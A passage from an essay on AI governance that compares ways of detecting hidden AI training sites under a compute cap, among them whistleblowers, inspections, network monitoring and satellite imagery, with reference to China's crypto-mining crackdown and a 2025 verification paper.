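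| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

The last row differs from the mining ban because a training network doesn't connect to a known mining pool, and most internet traffic is encrypted.

The middle column matters most to Beijing, which would be enforcing a cap on companies. Beijing already has some experience with the methods Rahman favors, since at least one region opened a platform for tips about mining. An inspector who found one small site could also search its contracts and network equipment for signs of the others.

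This approach would be weaker in China for two reasons. Many advanced Nvidia chips there are contraband, so buyers have reason to hide purchases that would otherwise appear in company accounts. Informants also need an official who will act on their reports, and in Fuzhou the party secretary was protecting the mine.

A foreign government would have to rely on the last column, where whistleblowers rate poorly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips as a separate problem from checking the sites that a country declares. For the hidden ones, it proposes staff interviews, whistleblower programs and national intelligence, supplemented by satellite images. These methods need little new technology, but the paper describes their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many people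 take part in a violation and how loyal they are. The paper concentrates on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A Chinese site that only files a declaration would usually be smaller than that, so it would be relevant mainly as part of a larger network.
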